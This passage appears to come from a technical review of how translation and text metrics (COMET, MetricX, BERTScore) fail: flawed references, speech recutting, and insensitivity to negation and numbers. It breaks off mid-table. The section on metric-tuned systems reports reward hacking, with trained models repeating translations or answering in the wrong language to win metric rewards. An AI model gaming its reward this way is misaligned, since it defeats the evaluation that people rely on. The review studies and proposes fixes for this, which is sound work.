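Translations with severe errors scored higher on both metrics than translations with none. Qiu and colleagues say this is because severe errors usually come from literal translation, which the metrics score highly. That can't be the full explanation, because scores would then keep rising as errors get worse, but they fall slightly from minor to severe errors. The main thing to explain is why the error-free translations scored low.

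The error-free group may have contained different kinds of posts. Very short or informal comments might be easy to translate but get low scores from metrics trained on ordinary sentences. A better test would compare a literal and a correct translation of the same post.

The data also limit how far the result generalises. All 1,444 examples are language models' English translations of Chinese social media posts. Equal numbers have human scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the set probably contains a higher share of bad translations than a typical system would produce. Raters had to give 0 to any translation that damaged a markup tag or placeholder, even if the wording was good. CometKiwi and xCOMET also worked without a reference. A reference worded as a question about the price might have exposed the mistake about metres.

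The results show that these metrics are a poor way to find bad translations of slang. xCOMET gave more than 0.7 to 29% of all the examples even though people had scored them 0 or 1. Half the set had those human scores, so xCOMET gave high scores to more than half of the bad translations. Across the whole set, the correlation with human scores was weak but positive, at 0.212 for CometKiwi and 0.055 for xCOMET. A high score on this material is therefore little guide to quality, though it doesn't indicate a bad translation.

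Language models agreed with the human scores more than CometKiwi did, but still not closely. Cohen's kappa was 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.338 for GPT-5.5 and 0.071 for CometKiwi. Giving the small model Qwen3-8B short notes on the slang raised its share of exactly correct scores from 32% to 44%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that judges mostly lack cultural knowledge. But they extracted the notes from the human reviewers' comments on each translation, so the notes probably contained part of the answer.

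### Faulty references

Sometimes COMET compares a good translation with a faulty reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in several years of WMT data, human annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The human reference ranked above every system in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

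Kim and colleagues tested how metrics respond by damaging references in seven ways. They scored the same output against the clean and the damaged reference, and counted a violation whenever the damaged one gave the higher score. These are the violation rates, averaged over translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean:

| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
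|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Parts left in the source language | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Written in a third language | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

The learned metrics had lower average rates, 8% for xCOMET and 7% for MetricX, against 15% for both chrF and BERTScore. The difference is due entirely to the last row. Without that row, chrF and BERTScore average between 1% and 2%, and the learned metrics average between 4% and 5%.

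The last row is also the hardest to believe. Suppose a correct output mentions the painter Vicente Siso, and the damaged reference says "Pablo Picasso" instead. The two texts have fewer characters in common, so chrF should fall. In the study it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Replacing a few names could hardly bring two texts that much closer together. The damaged references were probably more similar to the outputs in some other way, in which case the 27% and 23% for the learned metrics may also be too high. Kim and colleagues instead interpret the rise as the metric rewarding a corrupted reference.

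With that caveat, xCOMET failed more often on small changes than on large ones. Its violation rate was 38% for the segments with the fewest replaced names and 9% for those with the most. Real references resemble the first group, because 87% of the reference segments that contain a wrong name contain only one.

A low violation rate doesn't mean that the output got a fair score. When the reference was in a third language, chrF fell by 40 points, which counts as a success in this test even though the translation hadn't changed. What matters more to someone comparing systems is whether the ranking changes. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems, which gives 36 pairs, and counted the pairs whose order flipped:

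| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names replaced | 6–8 | 5–7 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Written in a third language | 0–1 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

The ranges cover the three language pairs. The other five kinds of damage flipped at most two pairs. Real references rarely all share the same fault, so the effect in an ordinary test set should be smaller. The study also didn't include wmt22-comet-da, the default COMET model.

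A test with natural errors in the references was less alarming. WMT24 has two human references for English to German, so the researchers scored one against the other, using only segments where the scored translation had no errors. xCOMET averaged 0.961 when the other reference was also clean and 0.910 when it was flawed. CometKiwi, which doesn't use references, fell further, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with flawed references were probably just harder to score.

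Evaluators can catch some bad references by comparing a metric's score with the score from its reference-free version. A large gap between the two was a good sign that the reference contained untranslated text or belonged to another segment. With xCOMET, the gap was no better than chance at detecting replaced names, so names need a separate check against the source.

### References made by machines at WMT26

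WMT (2026) told participants in its automatic metrics competition that any reference translations would be machine translations, either corrected by people (post-edited) or chosen and reviewed automatically (pseudo-references). The data format labels each reference as human, post-edited or pseudo. COMET-22 was one of the planned baselines, so its results there depend partly on the quality of these references.

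Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Ten of the pairs had no reference involving a human, so the researchers had to choose among many machine translations. Their final method relied mainly on MetricX because the COMET models were poor at separating good translations from very good ones. Among 1,409 translations that WMT25's human raters had judged the best for their paragraph, correlation with the human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

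The pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems with chrF. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking when scored against pseudo-references, and 0.82 when scored against the human translations. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for COMET or for the ten language pairs without human references.

However, the quality of the references varied. On a 100-point scale, human raters scored the reference within two points of the best competing systems when the method had chosen a translation by a leading general-purpose model, but 14 to 17 points worse when it had chosen one by a specialised open translation model.

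Pseudo-references can also inflate the scores of the systems that produced them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references and had the highest chrF score of any system, but came eighth in the human evaluation. Post-edited references could have a similar bias if the editors keep much of the original wording. Evaluators who use either kind should therefore publish which system produced each reference, as Kanojia and colleagues did.

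### Speech cut in the wrong place

In speech translation, recutting the output with mwerSegmenter can lower the score of a good translation. The tool places the cuts to minimize total word error rate, regardless of grammar or meaning.

Sperber, Bojar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks*, give an example from a conference talk. The speaker says that the precision of some quantities is known, and the German translation begins "gehen wir davon aus" ("we assume"). The segmentation tool left "gehen" as a stray word at the end of the previous segment, so the next segment lacked its main verb, although the full translation was grammatical.

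*Don't Discard Fixed-Window Audio Segmentation in Speech-to-Text Translation* (Amrhein and Haddow, 2022) gives the strongest evidence that segmentation affects COMET scores. Amrhein and Haddow corrected the cuts in 200 English-to-German segments by hand. BLEU barely changed, from 24.70 to 24.73, but COMET rose from −0.113 to 0.047, which was more than some of the differences between the methods they were comparing. They suggest COMET rose because it had been trained only on well-formed sentences. The test was small, however, and used an older COMET model whose scores could be negative.

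Post and Hoang (2025) ran a larger test with COMET-22 in *Effects of automatic alignment on speech translation metrics*. They joined text translations from 11 language pairs at WMT24 and split them again with an updated version of the tool. COMET fell by 0.7 to 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, while BLEU fell by only about 0.1. The loss varied by system. The best English-to-German system lost 1.8 points, but two weak ones lost 4.6 each.

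COMET ranked the systems in mostly the same order after the segments were recut. Its Kendall's tau with the human ranking averaged 0.69 on the original segments and 0.65 to 0.67 after recutting, well above the 0.44 for BLEU on the original segments. For Czech to Ukrainian, however, it fell from 0.82 to between 0.60 and 0.64. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so the tool needs to split the text into smaller units first. When it didn't, COMET scores fell by about 25 points.

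Post and Hoang used text because they knew of no speech data with suitable human ratings. Sperber and colleagues had ratings of real speech translations from professional translators, who saw each recut segment with its neighbours. COMET's correlation with the human ratings of systems was at least 0.96 in every condition, and overall it was slightly higher than chrF's. But each condition had only two to eight systems, often with large differences in quality, so a high correlation was easy to achieve.

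COMET did much worse when the researchers combined results from TED talks and computational linguistics talks. Its correlation with human ratings was between −0.36 and 0, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for chrF. A COMET score that indicates a good enough translation of a TED talk may therefore indicate a different quality for a computational linguistics talk.

The evidence suggests that recutting usually lowers COMET scores but often doesn't change how systems rank. An evaluator can compare two speech systems if the same tool has recut both. But it is unfair to compare a recut speech translation with a text translation scored on its original sentences, because recutting alone could cause a gap of one or two points.

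COMET also needs the source as text, which a speech test set may not have. Evaluators can use an automatic transcript or translate the reference back into the source language. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) finds that the transcript is the better choice if its word error rate is below about 20%. COMET depends only weakly on the source, so a few transcription errors should have little effect on its scores.

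A more serious problem with mwerSegmenter is that it must assign every word of the output to a segment. If a system invents a sentence, the tool attaches it to a neighbouring segment, and the metric may then miss the error, as *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) points out. That paper introduces an alternative, SEGALE, which splits the output into sentences and matches them to the reference by comparing embeddings. SEGALE can leave sentences unmatched. An unmatched sentence in the output was probably invented, and one in the reference was probably left out of the translation.

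Some speech researchers have already switched from mwerSegmenter to SEGALE. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) adopts SEGALE because mwerSegmenter often cut sentences in two. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) also adopts SEGALE, and describes another replacement, SoftSegmenter, as more accurate than mwerSegmenter.

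## Systems tuned to the metric that judges them

A metric's errors matter more when developers also use the metric to build the system it grades. They do so because learned metrics are inexpensive and often fairly accurate. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) tested the 2022 CometKiwi on pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart. For English to Chinese, CometKiwi scored the translation that people preferred higher in 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, it did so in only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The risk in building a system with the metric that grades it is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

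Developers can fit a system to a metric by using the metric to rerank the system's candidate translations, to guide minimum Bayes risk decoding, or to reward the system during training. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) counts eleven submissions that used minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine that used quality estimation separately.

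### Choosing among candidates

In reranking, the system writes several translations of the same text, a quality estimation metric scores each one, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with one another instead, using each in turn as the reference:

MBR score of y = average of u(y, y′) over all the other candidates y′

Here u is a metric such as COMET, and "risk" means expected loss. The system scores each candidate against the others, which it treats as possible correct translations, and outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

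Suppose a system has to translate "Der Zug fährt um neun ab" ("The train leaves at nine") and writes three candidates. The scores are invented:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | MBR score | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at nine" | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | **0.86** | 0.85 |
| B: "The train departs at nine" | 0.92 | – | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C: "The train arrives at nine" | 0.79 | 0.77 | – | 0.78 | **0.87** |

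MBR chooses A because A and B score well against each other, while reranking chooses C, which is wrong, because the quality estimation metric slightly overrates it. MBR can still choose wrongly when candidates share a mistake, as Kanojia and colleagues found when several were in the same wrong language. MBR is also slower because it needs 380 comparisons for 20 candidates, while reranking needs only 20 scores.

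Both methods select for the metric's errors as well as for quality. If 20 candidates are equally good and the metric's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top candidate will score about 3.7 points above the average. With 512 candidates, the gap is about 6 points. If the candidates' true quality also varies normally with a standard deviation of 2, the winner of 20 will score about 5.3 points above average, and half of that will be real. Reranking can therefore improve a system and still raise its score by more than the improvement justifies.

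When a system has been tuned to one metric, scoring it with another removes the part of its gain that isn't real improvement only if the two metrics make different errors. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that the scores of learned metrics often correlate highly with one another.

### The metric as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several translations of each text, the metric scores them, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Reranking can only choose from what the model already writes, but reinforcement learning can turn a rare output that the metric overrates into the model's normal behaviour.

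Early rewards counted the words an output shared with a reference, and Gehrmann recounts that models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Metrics based on meaning reduced that problem but had their own flaws. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan and colleagues (2023) used metrics to guide the training of translation models and found that BLEURT, a learned metric, has "universal translations", which are fixed texts that score highly whatever the reference is.

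Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, describe newer cases. They wanted to train language models to translate between many languages without any reference translations, so they used MetricX in its source-only mode as the reward. One example is an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese. On MetricX's 25-point scale, where lower is better, the outputs scored as follows:

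| Output | MetricX error points |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | 2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | 3.08 |
| A Chinese translation, written twice | 2.91 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end | 2.05 |

All four scores are close to the best possible. xCOMET was no stricter about the Korean translation, which it gave 97.9 out of 100.

The repeated translation exploits the design of MetricX, which can work with or without a reference and takes all its input as one joined text. Liu and colleagues think MetricX treats the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to repeat its translation in every output, but larger models didn't.

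Training a larger model, LLaMAX3-8B, with MetricX as the only reward raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%.

The proposed remedy, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. If a language identifier finds the wrong language, the reward is −25, the worst possible MetricX score with its sign reversed. Otherwise the reward is

−(MetricX error points) + 20 × F1

where F1 measures how well the words of the source and the output match in meaning. It combines precision (matched pairs divided by output words) and recall (matched pairs divided by source words). If nine words match between a ten-word source and a ten-word output, F1 is 0.9 and adds 18 points. If the model then invents five more words, precision falls to 9/15, F1 to 0.72 and the bonus to 14.4.

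The results for LLaMAX3-8B show what each check contributed. The two right-hand columns cover translation out of a group of test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that compares word pieces. Outputs in the wrong language receive the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
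| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR (both checks) | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens, so only WALAR came close to the right length. The language check would have seemed sufficient by xCOMET alone, even though it left the model's spBLEU lower than before training. Liu and colleagues saw the same conflict when they set the weight of the F1 term. Raising it from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but worsened MetricX from 4.4 to 5.3 error points. They used spBLEU to choose the weight because training had not optimised for that metric.

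### The two rankings of WMT25

Competitions show whether tuning changes which system wins. At IWSLT 2024, human raters ranked the system with the highest English-to-German COMET score third. A single result could have many causes, but WMT25 allows a comparison across 16 language pairs.

The organisers ranked all the systems automatically before the human evaluation, and Kocmi and colleagues warned that this preliminary ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR. The ranking combined xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, except for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where it used only a version of chrF. For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the gap between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal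 to the number of systems. They called the result "AutoRank", but it is a score rather than a position, so an AutoRank of 4.0 doesn't necessarily mean fourth place.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first automatically in 15 of the 16 pairs. With human raters it shared first place in only two, Italian and Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint best machine in 14. Other systems moved in both directions. The positions below leave out the human reference translations and follow the average scores, with statistical ties for first place counted as 1:

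| System | Language pair | Automatic position | Human position | Disclosed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Japanese | 1 | 7 | Metric rewards |
| In2x | English to Japanese | 2 | 12 | MBR |
| Kaze-MT | Japanese to Chinese | 4 | 9 | Reranking of 512 candidates |
| GemTrans | English to Russian | 7 | 14 | Metric rewards |
| GemTrans | English to Italian | 5 | 1 | Metric rewards |
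| Algharb | English to Ukrainian | 6 | 1 | MBR with a reranker |
| Algharb | English to Chinese | 4 | 1 | MBR with a reranker |
| Claude 4 | English to Chinese | 12 | 3 | None |

Many neighbouring systems were too close to separate, so a move of one or two places means little. For example, Algharb led in Chinese by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the raters for that language pair agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23).

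The warning about reranking doesn't explain the most prominent fall, which was Shy-hunyuan-MT's. Its team disclosed reinforcement learning, with xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge among the rewards, but neither reranking nor MBR. Kocmi and colleagues suggest in their discussion of the results that those rewards caused the fall, but in their conclusion they blame MBR. Algharb's team disclosed both MBR and reranking, and the system rose in Chinese and Ukrainian. Tuning to a metric is a reason to distrust a system's automatic score, but we can't use it to predict where human raters will place the system.

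The separate scores for English to Czech are more informative than the combined ranking:

| System | xCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| GemTrans | 0.596 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo, which disclosed using both MBR and quality estimation, had the second-highest xCOMET score, but human raters ranked it 17th of the 19 machine systems. The LLM judge put these five systems in the same order as people did. Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead over Gemini on xCOMET looks like a metric artefact, but the system was still good, coming second in Czech and first among the small, open systems in ten language pairs.

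Something other than tuning could also explain the differences between the rankings. The human raters watched the video, but the metrics scored the speech portion of the test against automatic transcripts, so they could penalise a system that used the audio to correct a transcription error.

### When people also prefer the tuned system

The best direct evidence that a metric reward can help comes from Liu and colleagues, who showed annotators translations by LLaMAX3-8B before and after WALAR training, in random order. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the annotators preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases, preferred the original model's in 24%, and rated the two as equal in 34%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's translation in 51% of cases and the original model's in 10%. These are clear improvements, but in only two of the 1,414 language directions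 on which the researchers tested the model automatically.

WMT25 allows a second before-and-after comparison because human raters scored both Command A and a version that its developer, Cohere, tuned for translation. The tuned version used preference training, step-by-step reasoning, and MBR over up to 20 candidates, with MetricX as the main metric. A lower AutoRank is better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, original | Human score, tuned |
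|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The automatic score improved in all six pairs. The human score improved in four and also rose slightly in Korean and Maasai. The gains can't all be attributed to MBR, since the tuned version differed in other ways too, but tuning partly to a metric was clearly compatible with better translation.

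Kocmi and colleagues report that systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that quality estimation metrics would probably miss. Human raters had instructions to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. The four systems with the best AutoRanks, all tuned with metrics or reranking, scored between 1.4 and 3.7 out of 100 in human evaluation, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Some untuned systems also scored close to zero, so systems can make this mistake without tuning.

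The difference between the Czech and Egyptian Arabic results suggests that tuning helps when the metric penalises the mistakes the system is likely to make, and hurts when it rewards one of them. LLaMAX3-8B fits this pattern, as it improved once its reward penalised extra words and output in the wrong language.

A judge told which language was requested can help distinguish the two outcomes, but not reliably. In preliminary results for Egyptian Arabic, xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi rated the tuned Command A above the original. GPT-4.1, whose instructions named the target language, correctly rated the original higher, by 80.0 to 75.4. Command A, judging with similar instructions, rated the tuned version higher, by 77.8 to 75.8.

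## BERTScore: compressed scores, negative scores and wrong answers that score well

BERTScore only measures how closely the words of an output match those of the reference, so a wrong answer can score well if it uses similar words to the right one. It does avoid the biases that COMET picks up from human ratings, because it isn't trained on them.

### From tokens to a score

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2020), in *BERTScore*, introduced the metric for translations and image captions. It starts from each token's embedding, which depends on context: "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". The software then compares every token in the reference with every token in the output, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

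cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose someone asks what a talk found. The reference answer is "the method improved accuracy" and a model answers "the approach raised accuracy slightly". The similarities might look like this (the figures are invented):

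| | the | approach | raised | accuracy | slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | **0.97** | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| method | 0.85 | **0.94** | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| improved | 0.82 | 0.84 | **0.93** | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| accuracy | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | **0.98** | 0.84 |

BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. This greedy matching lets several tokens match the same one. Here "raised" and "slightly" both match "improved".

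Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens, which are in bold:

recall = (0.97 + 0.94 + 0.93 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.955

Precision does the same for the output tokens, so it also includes the 0.88 for "slightly":

precision = (0.97 + 0.94 + 0.93 + 0.98 + 0.88) / 5 = 0.940

Recall tends to fall when the output leaves something out, and precision when it adds something. F1 combines the two, and it is the number most people mean by "BERTScore":

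F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.947

If the model had answered "the approach lowered accuracy slightly", it would have reversed the finding. But "lowered" and "improved" appear in similar contexts, so their similarity might still be 0.91. F1 would then be 0.943, only 0.004 lower.

An optional setting gives rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "weather" has a weight of 7.94 and "the" has 1.27. The setting is off by default because its benefit was inconsistent, according to the BERTScore software documentation. It could also make a missing "not" harder to detect, because "not" is common and would get a low weight.

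The score also depends on which language model supplies the embeddings and which layer they come from. The default for English is layer 17 of RoBERTa-large. Chinese defaults to its own BERT model, and most other languages default to a multilingual one. These models accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the software cuts off the rest.

### Rescaling a compressed score

A BERTScore can in theory be anything from −1 to 1, but scores from RoBERTa-large are often between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's creators in the software's repository. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the geometry of the embeddings, which would mean that even the vectors of unrelated words point in roughly similar directions. Greedy matching must also raise scores, since each token is scored only on its best match.

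A raw score of 0.93 therefore sounds better than it is. The creators' remedy is a linear change that sets unrelated text to 0 and leaves identical text at 1. If unrelated pairs have an average score of b, the line has to pass through 0 at b and through 1 at 1, so its slope is 1 / (1 − b). For a raw score X, this gives

rescaled score = (X − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average BERTScore of randomly paired sentences from a large collection of web text. The number of pairs is given as half a million in the note and a million in the paper, but either is enough for a stable average. Each combination of language, model and layer has its own baseline, with separate values for precision, recall and F1.

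The documentation gives an example in which an F1 of 0.9593 becomes 0.7590. Solving the formula for b gives

b = (0.9593 − 0.7590) / (1 − 0.7590) = 0.831

With this baseline, other raw scores convert as follows:

| Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 0.959 | 0.76 |
| 0.930 | 0.59 |
| 0.900 | 0.41 |
| 0.850 | 0.11 |
| 0.831 | 0 |
| 0.800 | −0.18 |

Rescaling makes every difference about six times larger, so a raw gap of 0.01 becomes about 0.06. The scores are easier to read but contain no more information, because the random variation grows by the same factor.

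Raw scores are easy to publish by mistake. An early version of the documentation gave the same command for raw and rescaled scores. The page for a later version, *bert-score 0.3.13*, adds the missing option that turns on rescaling.

### What a negative score means

A negative score means the output is less similar to the reference than the average unrelated pair of sentences. Since b is an average, many unrelated pairs also score below zero. With b at 0.831, the lowest possible score is about −10.8, though real scores are far higher.

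Negative scores are more likely when a model replies in the wrong language, refuses to answer or writes one or two words where the reference has a paragraph. These are plausible explanations for the negative scores in MCIF. A negative score does not mean that the output contradicts the reference, because a contradiction usually repeats most of the reference's words and so scores well above zero.

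A positive score is also weak evidence of quality. The baseline comes from random pairs of web sentences, which rarely share a topic. In a test about one scientific talk, even a wrong answer is likely to share vocabulary with the reference and score above zero.

Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems if they all use the same baseline. The formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, so a higher raw score stays higher. Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau with human ratings also stay the same.

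With different baselines, the order can change. These figures are invented:

| | Raw score | Baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in language A | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Answers in language B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Language A has the higher raw score and language B the higher rescaled score, but neither result shows in which language the model answers better. Rescaling lines up the two ends of the scale, but a score of 0.5 can still represent different quality in each language. BERTScore's default settings would use three different language models for MCIF's four languages.

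Two English scores may not be comparable either. The default in gec-metrics' *gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore module* is a smaller BERT model with rescaling on, while modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score* uses a newer model, ModernBERT, with rescaling off. Even the creators' own examples imply slightly different baselines for the same model and layer. In the rescaling note, an average of 0.9311 on German-to-English translations becomes 0.5758, which implies a baseline of 0.838 instead of 0.831. The software prints a code with the model, layer, weighting and version. According to its documentation, researchers should publish that code with their scores.

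### Changed numbers

A 2% rise in revenue is very different from a 20% rise, but Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, report a BERTScore of 0.97 between two sentences that differ only in that figure. They also compared three versions of another sentence:

| Sentences compared | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| "Revenue increased by 3.56%." and "Revenue increased by 4%." | 0.9639 |
| "Revenue increased by 4%." and "Revenue increased by 40%." | 0.9764 |

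An answer that rounded the figure correctly would therefore score lower than one ten times too high. The tokeniser splits "3.56" into three tokens but keeps "4" and "40" whole, so some of the gap probably comes from the extra tokens rather than the size of the number.

For a larger test, Huang and colleagues collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from company filings, financial news and social media. They changed one number at a time, either by a random amount or by a rule such as adding a digit or shifting a date, and GPT-4o mini screened out implausible results. They then tested whether smaller changes got higher scores:

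| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to a sentence scores above the largest | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| Kendall's tau for all the changes to a sentence | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Smaller change in one sentence scores above a larger change in another | 67% | 48% | 50% |

These figures are for a standard BERT model. FinBERT, which had further training on financial documents, scored within two points of it on every accuracy test. Huang and colleagues did not test RoBERTa-large.

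The paper concludes that BERTScore largely ignores the size of numbers. The first row suggests otherwise, since a larger change to the same sentence usually lowered the score more. The 48% in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures a change by subtracting one written number from the other. The paper's definition gives "15%" and "15M" the same value of 15, so rewriting "110 million" as "0.11 billion" counts as a large change, although the amounts are equal. A change from 1,000 to 1,010 also counts as larger than one from 2 to 8. Some of the expected answers that BERTScore failed to match may therefore have been wrong.

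The more serious problem for grading answers is that a wrong number lowers BERTScore only slightly. FinNuE compares altered sentences only with one another. A more useful test would compare an answer with the wrong figure to a correct answer in different words.

### Reversed findings

The problem with negation has been known since at least 2022. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) review several earlier studies. In one, BERTScore stayed high when researchers negated one sentence of each pair. In another, researchers damaged sentences step by step and found that metrics based on language models were much less sensitive to negation than to other damage. Anschütz and colleagues link this to a weakness in BERT itself. When researchers hid the word for a category in a sentence, BERT predicted the same word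 whether or not the sentence contained "not".

Training can make a metric more sensitive to negation. Anschütz and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of BLEURT on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. But its sensitivity to shuffled words was only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20, perhaps because the underlying model was so small.

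*MedMeta* shows how much a reversed finding can matter in longer texts. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, used 81 medical meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of earlier studies. Language models received the abstracts of those studies and had to write the conclusion of the meta-analysis. In a second version, the researchers first negated the claims in every abstract. The models accepted the false evidence and wrote false conclusions. Three LLMs acting as judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one:

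| Model | Judges, correct evidence | Judges, negated evidence | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| O4 Mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |

For five of the seven models in the study, BERTScore was slightly higher for the conclusions from negated evidence. These differences were smaller than the margin of error, so BERTScore did not separate true conclusions from false ones.

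The researchers checked the judges' scores against those of nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science, and the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.81. The check left out the conclusions from negated evidence, but it compared conclusions written with the correct abstracts to conclusions written from memory. For Gemma 27B, people scored the conclusions written with abstracts about one point higher out of five. BERTScore also failed to reflect this difference in quality, at 0.840 with abstracts and 0.845 without.

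If these BERTScores come from the default English model, they are low, although Ha and colleagues describe them as high. Rescaling with that model's baseline of 0.831 turns a raw 0.840 into 0.05 and 0.855 into 0.14, so even the best conclusions were barely closer to the published ones than random sentences are to each other. The conversion is approximate because the baseline comes from pairs of single sentences and these conclusions are longer.

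### The right field but the wrong answer

In *BackTrend*, an AI system receives an established research topic, such as large language models, and has to name lines of research that were obscure in its early years but later became important. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, counted a prediction as correct only if it named the same specific subject as a reference phrase. The human and judge scores below are F1 scores for correct predictions. For BERTScore, the researchers joined all of a system's predictions into one text and compared it with the joined references. All figures are out of 100:

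| System | People | LLM judge | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-30B with retrieval | 8.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DR-Tulu-8B | 6.9 | 6.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 5.0 | 4.4 | 83.1 |

People in the study ranked seven systems. The one they ranked last came second on BERTScore, and the one they ranked first came fourth. The seven BERTScores were all within 2.5 points of each other. Every system missed most of the references, but someone who saw only those scores would think they all did well.

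Zhou and colleagues also scored single phrases. In two cases, a wrong prediction beat a correct one from the same system:

| Reference | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
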